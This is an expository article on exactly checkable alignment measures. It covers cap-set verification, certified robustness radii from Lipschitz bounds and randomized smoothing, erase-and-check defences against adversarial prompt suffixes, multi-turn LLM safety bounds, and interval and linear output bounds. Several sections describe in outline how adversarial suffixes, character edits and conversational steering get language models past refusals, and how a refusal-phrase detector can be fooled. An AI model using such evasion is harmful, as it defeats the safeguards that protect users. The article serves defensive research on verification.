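# Exactly checkable measures for AI alignment: certified bounds and compact proofs

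## What makes a score exactly checkable

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In most measurements of it, researchers give a model hundreds or thousands of prompts, grade the responses and report a percentage. The percentage describes the responses they collected, and how well it predicts other responses is a matter of judgement. A smaller line of research, with roots in the verification of ordinary software, looks for statements about a model that a computer can check exactly. One such statement is that no small change to a given image alters a classifier's decision. Another is that a language model breaks a given rule with a probability below 3%. A *certificate* is the data that lets a checker confirm such a statement without trusting whoever produced the data.

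In a few mathematical problems, an AI system has proposed a new object, and a short program was enough to determine whether it had the required properties. The best-known case is the cap-set problem, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The cap-set check

The problem concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. There are $3^n$ such points in dimension $n$. Addition wraps around after 2, so 2 + 1 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they sum to 0 in every coordinate. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find how large one can be.

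Any two points fix the third point on their line: it is the one that brings the sum to 0 everywhere. To check a set, a program takes each pair, computes the third point and looks for it in the set. For the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) there are six pairs:

| Pair | Third point on the line |
| --- | --- |
| (0,0), (0,1) | (0,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0) | (2,0) |
| (0,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |
| (0,1), (1,0) | (2,2) |
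| (0,1), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (1,0), (1,1) | (1,2) |

None of the third points is in the set, so these four points form a cap set. Adding (2,2) as a fifth point would make the check fail at the pair (0,0), (1,1).

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) reported a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, beating the previous record of 496. The system, FunSearch, couples a language model with an evaluation program. The language model writes a short function that gives each of the 6,561 points a priority. Fixed code then goes through the points in order of priority and keeps every point that forms no line with two points it has already kept. The evaluation program returns the size of the result if it is a cap set, and nothing otherwise. In their announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) describe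 the evaluation program as the guard against the language model's wrong ideas.

The 512-point set in dimension 8 was hard to find. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around $3^{1600}$, and the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* records that only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. A laptop can check the set in about a second, since it has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs and each pair takes eight additions and one lookup. The check doesn't depend on how the points were found, so it works equally well with newer models than the one behind FunSearch, which is long out of date. In November 2026, *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden) gave cap sets of 1,104 points in dimension 9 and 5,744 in dimension 11, with help from OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra. Holden supplies written proofs for both, and exact pair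 checks confirm them independently.

We can check exactly that FunSearch's set in dimension 8 has 512 points and that no three of them lie on a line, but this check does not show whether 512 is the largest possible size. The maximum is known only up to dimension 6, as *Algebraic capsets* (Grace and Voloch, 2026) notes, and in dimension 6 it is 112. In dimension 8, fixing the last two coordinates divides the space into nine slices of dimension 6. Each slice can hold at most 112 points of a cap set, so the whole space can hold at most 1,008. The maximum in dimension 8 is therefore between 512 and 1,008 inclusive, and Holden's table of records still lists 512 as the best lower bound.

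The gap is wide because the two bounds need different kinds of evidence. A single example of a larger set raises the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound requires a proof that rules out every set above the new bound. The gap persists as the dimension grows. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, a preprint by Lu (2026), puts the growth of the maximum at more than 2.2292 per dimension, while the proven upper bound is about 2.7551. Similarly, one bad input refutes a safety claim about a neural network, but no number of good inputs proves it.

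### Four conditions for a good automatic score

Cap-set size worked well as a score for an automatic search because four things were true of it at once.

- Finding a good answer is hard. Otherwise the score would be of little interest.
- Checking an answer is cheap, so that the search can afford to check millions.
- The score is graded. A set of 480 points beats one of 450, and the search can climb from one to the other.
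- The score is itself the goal. Mathematicians want large cap sets, and the score is the size of a cap set.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch suits problems that have, among other traits, an efficient evaluator and a graded score. They considered theorem proving out of scope at the time because it was unclear how to give a failed proof a useful partial score. But a graded score matters for the search and hardly at all for the certificate, because a yes-or-no check can be just as exact.

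The last condition holds by definition in the cap-set case, but not fully in online bin packing, the other main problem in the same work. In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule has to place each in a bin, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch scored candidate rules by the number of bins they used on a set of generated examples. That number is exact for those examples, but the goal is a rule that packs well on items that have yet to arrive. The researchers therefore had to test the winning rule on separate data. On OR4, which has the largest instances of the four test sets in the standard OR-Library benchmark, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 4.94% for the standard "best fit" rule. The improvement carried over to the new data, but that is an experimental finding, which the exact score did not guarantee.

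Alignment measures fail this condition more often than any of the others. For example, a program can count exactly how many of a model's responses a toxicity classifier flags, but the goal is a model that does not abuse people. A model can have a low count and still be abusive, especially when a search program is minimizing the count.

### What there is to check in a neural network

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network multiplies and adds these numbers using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative values with 0 (known as ReLU), and repeats these steps over several layers. The output is a list of scores. An image classifier produces one score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. A language model produces one score for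 each token (a word or piece of a word), then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Training sets a network's weights. The weights are then fixed, and, apart from rounding differences, the same input always gives the same scores. So a trained network is as definite an object as a list of 512 points, and a precise claim about it is either true or false. Checking that claim can take far more work, though. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take just three slightly different values, there would be $3^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{374}$. That is too many to check one by one, as can be done for cap sets.

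A *specification* is the precise statement that a checker has to settle, including which model and inputs it covers and what must hold of the outputs. A checking method is *sound* if it never confirms a false claim, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every claim of the kind it handles as true or false.

The cap-set check over all pairs is both sound and complete. A program that tested only 1,000 pairs picked at random would be unsound. If a set of 512 points contained exactly one line, only three of its 130,816 pairs would reveal it, and the program would miss all three about 98 times in 100. A check that accepts a set only if no coordinate equals 2 is sound but incomplete. Three values from 0 and 1 can add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal, so three different points of such a set never lie on a line. This check confirms the four-point example without testing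 any pairs. But in dimension 8 only 256 points avoid the value 2, so it can never confirm a set of 512, even one that contains no line.

Methods for neural networks make the same trade-off. When every step of a network is built from straight-line pieces, as ReLU is, a checker can in principle settle the question exactly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that tools usually gain efficiency by instead enclosing the output within bounds that allow for approximation error. Complete checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice the time required can grow extremely fast with network size. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification methods where safety is at stake. A certificate needs soundness above all, because an unsound method can return "safe" for an unsafe model, while an incomplete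 method is merely inconvenient because it sometimes returns "unknown".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rules of the field's annual competition. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property, nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. The organisers usually do not know the true answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a *counterexample*, an input on which the property fails, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input.

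### Three forms of statement

The exact results that exist for neural networks come in three forms, and some properties that people care about fit none of them.

**(a) For every input in a set, the output stays in a set.** *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, $\Phi$ on the input $x$ and $\Psi$ on the output $N(x)$, and the claim is

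$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \Phi(x), \quad \Psi(N(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

In the most common example, the network gives one image scores of, say, 2.1 for "seven", 1.4 for "one" and 0.3 for "nine". The condition $\Phi$ holds for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small $\epsilon$, and $\Psi$ requires "seven" to keep the highest score. The margin is 0.7 for the original image, and the claim is that it stays above 0 for every image that satisfies $\Phi$. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, identifies network verification as the only technique it covers that determines whether *any* input in a declared set can change a component's output.

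**(b) The average score over an input distribution is at least $b$.** Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over inputs $t$ with their correct labels $l$, $M$ is the model and $f$ is a scoring function. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the model's accuracy. This form tolerates some failures, which form (a) does not, and in exchange gives no protection for any particular input.

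**(c) The probability that a response passes an oracle lies between two numbers.** An *oracle* is a fixed program that labels a model's response as acceptable or not. Language models need this form because they draw their responses at random, so that the same prompt can produce a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define the quantity in question as a sum over all complete responses $s$ to a prompt $p$:

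$$P = \sum_{s} \mu_p(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \text{ passes}], \qquad P_{LB} \le P \le P_{UB}.$$

The factor $\mu_p(s)$ is the probability that the model gives response $s$, and the bracket is 1 if the oracle accepts $s$ and 0 otherwise. Since it is not possible to enumerate all the responses, the result is a lower and an upper bound on $P$.

A claim of any form can be true but uninformative. "The accuracy is at least 0%" and "the probability lies between 0 and 1" are *vacuous bounds* because they hold for any model. A claim of form (a) is vacuous if no input satisfies its condition $\Phi$, since it is then true whatever the network does. For form (b), Gross and colleagues place every proof between an empty proof, which requires no computation and gives a vacuous bound, and a brute-force proof, which runs the model on every input and gives the exact average but requires an enormous amount of computation.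 They measure *bound tightness* as the ratio of the proven bound to the true value. For example, a proof that accuracy is at least 60% has a tightness of 0.75 if the model's real accuracy is 80%.

### From a wish to a statement

People start with a goal such as "the model does not leak private addresses", not with a bound on $P$. The privacy test from Wadhwa and colleagues can be used to translate this goal into form (c), but each step of the translation loses some of the goal's original meaning.

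1. "Private addresses" becomes a list, in their case 3,294 email addresses from the public archive of mail from the company Enron. Home addresses and phone numbers drop out, and so does the email address of everyone who is not on the list. The listed addresses are themselves already public, so they stand in for the private data that one would really worry about.
2. "Leak" becomes a text match: a response fails if it contains a listed address. An address spelled out in words passes. The match can err the other way too. Each prompt shows the model five names with their addresses and then a sixth name, and a response that merely repeats one of the five fails if that address is on the list, although the model has revealed nothing.
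3. "The model" becomes one particular set of weights, sampled at temperature 1 (each token drawn with exactly the probability that the network computed) and cut off after 16 tokens. The statement does not extend to a later fine-tuned version, to other sampling settings, or to an address that would have appeared at token 20.
4. The wish covered anything that anyone might ask. A statement of form (c) covers one prompt. The test has 50 such prompts as its base requests, which the researchers then place in many adversarial contexts, and that is still a tiny part of what users type.
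5. "Does not" becomes a probability. Demanding zero would make the statement false for practically every language model, because the last step of the calculation gives every token some positive probability. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the response passes with a probability of at least 0.9, so a "safe" prompt may still produce a listed address one time in ten.

The claim is then that, for these weights, this prompt, temperature 1 and at most 16 tokens, the probability that the response contains none of the 3,294 addresses lies between $P_{LB}$ and $P_{UB}$. Suppose a program has found harmless responses with a total probability of 0.55 and responses that contain a listed address with a total of 0.25, and has not examined the remaining 0.20. Then $P_{LB}$ is 0.55 and $P_{UB}$ is 0.75, since everything unexamined might be harmless. The upper bound is below the chosen threshold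 of 0.9, so the prompt is not safe by that threshold, and examining the rest cannot change that verdict.

Not all of these losses come from demanding exactness. An ordinary benchmark for address leaks also needs a list, a matching rule, a sampling setting and a choice of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) rely on the same oracles. They also accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every guarantee is relative to the chosen oracle. This seems right, and it means that an exact method removes sampling error but still depends on the choice of oracle. The danger is mostly in presentation, because a reader who sees the words "proven bound" may well take them to apply to the original wish.

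### Proof, statistical certificate, estimate

A claim about a model, such as "on this prompt, the model produces a listed address less than 1% of the time", can rest on strong or weak evidence.

Someone might sample 1,000 responses, find no address in any of them and report a leak rate of 0%. That figure is an *estimate*, which may be very close to the true rate but doesn't by itself bound the error.

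The same 1,000 responses support a stronger claim. If the true leak rate were 0.3% or more, 1,000 independent responses would all be leak-free less than 5% of the time. So we can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. This is a *statistical certificate*, a guarantee that holds except with a stated small probability. Whoever relies on it has to know that the draws were random and that nobody ran the test twenty times and kept the best result, so they have to trust the person who produced it on those points.

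A *deterministic proof* has no such exception. If a program adds up the exact probabilities of harmless responses until the total reaches 99.5%, then the leak rate is at most 0.5%, and anyone with the weights can repeat the sum. Although the proof is stronger evidence, its bound is looser than the statistical certificate's 0.3%, and for large models proofs often give a looser bound or none at all.

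A result can be proved exactly even if the search that found it was random. FunSearch sampled its programs at random and failed to find a cap set of size 512 in 136 of 140 runs, but the set it did find is certain to be a cap set because checking it involves no chance. The guarantee becomes statistical when the conclusion covers cases that the program did not examine. Wadhwa and colleagues combine both kinds of guarantee. They compute deterministic bounds for each of 300 prompts drawn at random from a much larger collection, then state with 95% confidence what fraction of the whole collection is risky.

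## Computing a certified robustness radius

An attacker who knows an image classifier can usually make it choose a wrong label with a change to the image too small for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that many defences looked strong until someone tried a better attack. A *certified radius* is a distance around a given input within which the model's decision provably stays the same, whatever attack is tried.

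The distance is usually Euclidean. A change $\delta$ to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, has length $\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots}$, so changing four values by 0.1 each gives a length of 0.2. The true radius of an image is the distance to the nearest image that gets a different label. A successful attack at distance 2 shows that the true radius is at most 2, and a certificate for 0.5 shows that it is at least 0.5. *LiST* (2026) describes the same relationship for whole test sets, where attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound.

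Two ways of computing a radius need little more than running the network. A third, set propagation, passes a whole region of inputs through the layers.

### A radius from a Lipschitz constant

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if changing its input by any distance $d$ changes its output by at most $L \cdot d$.

Suppose that the map from pixels to scores is $L$-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance and that the top score leads the next one by $m$. The shortest way to close the lead is to lower the top score by $m/2$ and raise the other by $m/2$. That moves the list of scores by $\sqrt{(m/2)^2 + (m/2)^2} = m/\sqrt{2}$, and the input has to move by at least $1/L$ times as much. The certified radius is therefore

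$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For the earlier image, where the score for "seven" is 0.7 higher than the score for "one", the radius is about 0.495 if $L$ is 1 and about 0.05 if $L$ is 10. Multiplying every score by 10 does not change the radius, because it multiplies both the 0.7 lead and $L$ by 10.

Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). But computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so people usually multiply the constants of the layers instead, which gives a valid upper bound that is often far too large. For example, suppose one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 2, so the product is 4. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be.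 With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the certified radius is too small to be useful.

The remedy is to design the network so that the product is accurate. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and so is the constant of any sequence of orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds an image classifier from such matrices. The classifier leaves out attention, which language models use to combine information from different positions, because attention has no simple Lipschitz limit. Instead, it shifts some of the numbers at each position to neighbouring positions, which can't increase the distance between two inputs.

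Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues take small steps that almost preserve orthogonality, then replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. The certificate depends on the last replacement because the formula needs a limit that holds for the stored weights. If 100 layers each had a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product would be about 1.105, and a radius computed with $L = 1$ would be too large by that factor.

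### A radius from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers. Cohen and colleagues were not the first to propose it, but they proved the radius that the field now uses. The method turns a base classifier into a new, *smoothed* classifier. To label an image $x$, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If the most common label has a share of at least $p$ among all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half, the certified radius is

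$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst network that fits the evidence. Suppose we know that 99% of the noisy copies of $x$ get the label "seven", but not where the other 1% lie. If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Points far out in the direction of $\delta$ are much more common in the new cloud than in the old one. In the worst case, all the wrong labels are therefore on those points, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.

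Along that direction the noise follows a bell curve. A boundary that cuts off 1% of it lies 2.33 standard deviations from $x$, or a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, this worst network still labels $\Phi(2.33 - 1)$, or 91%, of the copies "seven". At a distance of 1.0 the share is 63%, and at 1.16 it is half. Any other network with the same starting share labels at least as many copies "seven" at each distance, so "seven" keeps its majority everywhere within 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone can't support a larger radius, because the worst network's majority label changes just beyond 1.16.

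If the checker also has an upper limit $q$ on each other label's share, the radius becomes $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q))$. This helps when many labels split the remainder. With $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.38, compared with 0.13 from the simpler formula.

Both routes divide a lead by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that smoothing makes $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's share a Lipschitz function of the image, with constant $1/\sigma$. The noise supplies this constant, which a standard network lacks. The radius $\sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$ is therefore the lead $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ divided by $1/\sigma$.

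Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the checker draws samples and uses a lower confidence bound, which makes the certificate statistical. It picks the candidate label from a small batch, then counts how often that label appears in a fresh one. If all $n$ copies in the fresh batch get that label and we accept a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound is the value of $p$ for which $p^n = 0.001$, as with the 1,000 leak-free responses earlier.

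| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

With 100,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 1.9, however robust the classifier is, and using ten times as many copies raises that limit by less than 0.3. Adding more noise also raises the limit, but it obscures the image. Even $\sigma = 0.5$ is heavy noise, with a standard deviation of about 127 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

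A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. If every value shifts by the same amount $t$, the change has length $t\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4\,t$. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows a shift of 0.021 in every value, or about 5 levels out of 255. The attacker could also switch a single value from its minimum to its maximum, a change of length 1.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A company that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network, to avoid running it many times per image, has no robustness guarantee for the system it deploys.

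### Certified accuracy on images

Researchers summarize a test set by its *certified accuracy* at a chosen radius: the share of images that the model labels correctly and for which it has a certified radius at least that large. Cohen and colleagues gave the first widely used figures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each radius they chose the best $\sigma$:

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy of the classifier | Certified accuracy at this radius | Best $\sigma$ |
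| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Since then, researchers have improved smoothing mostly by removing noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. They do this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, so the method works with an ordinary pretrained classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the added noise imperfectly, so its output differs slightly from the images the classifier was trained on. According to the paper, training the classifier to handle this difference gave the best certified accuracies for changes measured by Euclidean distance on ImageNet and two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

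*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from BEiT-large, a classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, and adds noise with $\sigma$ between 1.0 and 2.0. It finds that taking a vote over five cleaned versions instead of using one raises certified accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy. The vote helps on easy images, where it pushes the top label's share, which determines the radius, closer to 1. The test covers 250 images, so the results are uncertain by up to about six percentage points either way, and small differences between methods mean little.

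Most Lipschitz networks used to have at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues trained networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They report certified accuracy up to 8% above earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1, with gains that had not levelled off as the networks grew. Their certificates are deterministic, so a comparison with smoothing has to consider accuracy, the kind of guarantee and the computation the check requires.

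Some figures look much better because they use a different distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 83.8% at radius 0.5 and 75.7% at radius 3.0, on a small Nvidia Jetson computer. These radii are in $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An $\ell_1$ change of 3.0, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by a quarter of a brightness level, while a Euclidean change of 3.0 moves each by almost 14 levels. The 75.7% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 12% in the table above, though the certificates may well be useful, particularly on cheap hardware.

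### Added tokens

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so it can't be changed by a tiny amount the way an image can be brightened slightly. The natural distance between two prompts is the fewest tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. One well-known attack adds apparent gibberish to a harmful request, which makes a model answer when it would otherwise have refused.

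*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a certificate against adversarial prompts. It needs a harm filter, a program that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. The method erases 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, runs the filter on every version, and flags the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

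Suppose that $d$ is 20 and an attacker adds 14 tokens to a harmful request. One of the versions that erase-and-check tests has exactly those 14 tokens erased, so it is the original request. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt, whatever the 14 tokens were. The argument involves no noise, and its only assumption about the filter is that it always gives the same answer for the same text. The guarantee does not cover attacks of more than 20 tokens.

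The certificate extends the filter's accuracy on clean prompts to prompts with suffixes, but it can't improve that accuracy. If the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests in a test set without any added text, then erase-and-check provably catches at least 90% of them with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. The attacker needs no suffix for the other 10%. Someone who can reword the request has an easier way in, because the reworded version is a new clean prompt that the filter may miss.

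The method wrongly flags more harmless prompts than a single run of the filter would. With $d = 20$ the filter runs 21 times, and each run can raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and the errors were independent, the method would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because versions of one prompt resemble each other, but Kumar and colleagues report that accuracy on safe prompts falls as $d$ grows, especially with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. They name running time as the main limitation, and it grows quickly for stronger attackers. If the added tokens may form one block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter has to check 1,811 versions for $d = 20$. If the tokens may be scattered, it has to check 166,751 versions even for $d = 3$.

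### Two certificates for language models from 2026

Conversations give an attacker many tries. If a model's worst-case chance of staying safe is 0.95 per turn, multiplying these chances guarantees only 0.60 over ten turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this bound in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They sort conversations into a few clusters, bound the chance of staying safe within each cluster and at each move between clusters, and multiply along the worst path. They also add a "persistence" condition, which requires that, with probability at least $\beta$ per turn, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. They report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, has at least a 0.55 chance of staying safe over five turns and 0.32 over ten. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the bound over twenty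 turns is 0.02.

I would not call these numbers certificates in the sense used here.

The definition is based on the worst edit of up to five characters that an attacker could make. The experiments instead test 100 random edits per cluster and measure the share of safe responses, which is an average. There are more than 50 trillion ways to replace five letters in a 60-character prompt. If one edit in 1,000 breaks the model, 100 random edits will miss all such edits about 90% of the time, while an attacker needs to find only one.

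The condition Liu and colleagues give for the persistence argument to improve the bound can never be met. They require $\beta$, the guaranteed probability of persistence, to exceed the worst-case chance of staying safe for one turn, but persistence requires staying safe and something more. They report 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for the worst case on LLaMA-2, which only estimation error can explain. Their combined formula equals the cluster-based bound multiplied by $\beta$ once for each change of cluster. Because $\beta$ is at most 1, the result can't exceed the cluster-based bound, yet they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for the clusters alone.

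The guarantee also rests on assumptions about what counts as an attack and what counts as safe. Liu and colleagues state that it covers small character edits around given messages, not an attacker who leads the conversation step by step towards a harmful request. They tested that kind of attack with fixed templates, and the models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, but an attacker who adapts to the responses would be a harder test. The default detector labels a response safe if it matches a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", so a response that begins with those words and then gives the harmful instructions would pass.

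In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study random changes to a prompt rather than changes chosen by an attacker. The changes preserve the prompt's meaning and include typing errors, invisible characters and different ways of numbering the options. They use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and classification tasks in which the first token of the response is the answer. A certificate here means that the answer stays correct for at least 90% of the random changes to a prompt.

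The method compares the correct answer's lead with the shift caused by changes to the prompt. Suppose the changes lower the lead by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts at most 10% of cases more than 3.16 standard deviations (here 1.58) from the average. A lead above 1.0 + 1.58 = 2.58 is therefore enough for a certificate. If a correction to the model's scores removes the average shift, the lead only needs to exceed 1.58. With such a correction, the average share of prompts with a Chebyshev certificate rose from 8–32% to 14–64%, depending on the model and the type of change. Accuracy on unchanged prompts fell on average in every case, by 1% to 16%.

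The weak point is again the step from samples to a guarantee. Chebyshev's inequality requires the true average and variance of the shift, but a finite sample of changed prompts gives only estimates. Zhou and colleagues also prove a stricter version, for which they estimate the range of the shift from samples. Its theorem requires that no set of changes be more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution over a continuous range. Typing errors and numbering styles don't meet this condition because they form a finite list. Each item on the list has a positive probability, but the uniform distribution gives it zero, so no fixed number is large enough. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the models answered almost all changed versions of certified prompts correctly, which is good experimental evidence that the estimates are cautious, but not a proof.

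### Reading a radius

A certified radius applies to a single input, so it has to be computed again for each new photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of a test set that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate at a given radius. In the ImageNet result of 49% at radius 0.5, the classifier mislabels 33% of the images and labels the other 18% correctly but without a certificate at that radius. Some of that 18% may be as robust as the certified images. The 49% estimates the chance that a new photograph will be correctly labeled and certified at radius 0.5 only if the photograph comes from the same kind of source as the test set.

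The choice of distance determines which changes the certificate covers. ImageNet photographs at the usual 224×224 pixels have 150,528 values, so if every value shifts by the same amount, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows a shift of only about a third of a brightness level. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which permits a larger $\sigma$ and a larger radius. Still, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many values enough to take it far outside any radius in the table, though a person sees the same picture.

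For a smoothing certificate, the confidence level applies to each image separately. If the failure probability is 0.001 per image, the probability of at least one false certificate in a test set of 500 images is up to 39%. One false certificate hardly affects a percentage over the whole set, but it matters to someone who relies on the certificate for a particular image, and more so if the person who ran the check repeated it until it passed. A Lipschitz certificate has no failure probability if the value of $L$ is correct.

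Finally, a classifier can achieve a large radius by giving up accuracy. One that gives every image the same label has an infinite certified radius everywhere and an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet. The ordinary accuracy of the 2019 smoothed classifiers fell from 67% to 44% as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1.00. Similarly, a chatbot that replies "I cannot" to every message counts as perfectly safe under the refusal-phrase detector, over any number of turns.

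## Computing verified bounds on a network's outputs

In set propagation, a program works through the network layer by layer, computing a region that contains every value each layer can produce for a given set of inputs. The region may also include values the layer can't produce. The last layer's region gives a *verified output bound*, a guaranteed upper or lower limit on an output. This bound can yield a certified radius, but the same calculation also works for claims unrelated to robustness.

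A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Since ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, $y$ is $|x|$, the absolute value of $x$. The true maximum of $y$ is 1. The claim to prove is $y \le 1.5$.

### Interval propagation

The method that requires the least computation stores a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, the program uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight.

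In the example, $x$ and $-x$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$. ReLU turns each range into $[0, 1]$, so the sum lies in $[0, 2]$. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the result is "unknown". The sum could equal 2 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the separate ranges do not record that both ReLUs depend on the same $x$.

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but its bounds get looser with depth because each stage takes in impossible values from the stage before and adds new ones. Suppose the network then computes $2y - 1$, feeds it into another pair of ReLUs of the same kind, and repeats this for several stages. The true value of $2y - 1$ is again between −1 and 1, so the true maximum is 1 after every stage. The intervals give $y \le 2$ after one stage, which puts $2y - 1$ in $[-1, 3]$. The next two ReLUs then have the ranges $[0, 3]$ and $[0, 1]$, so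 the second bound is 4. The third is 8, and after ten stages the bound is 1,024.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. If the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the upper line is

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, this gives $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. When the program adds the two lines, the $x$ terms cancel and the result is $y \le 1$. This proves the claim, and 1 is also the exact maximum of $y$.

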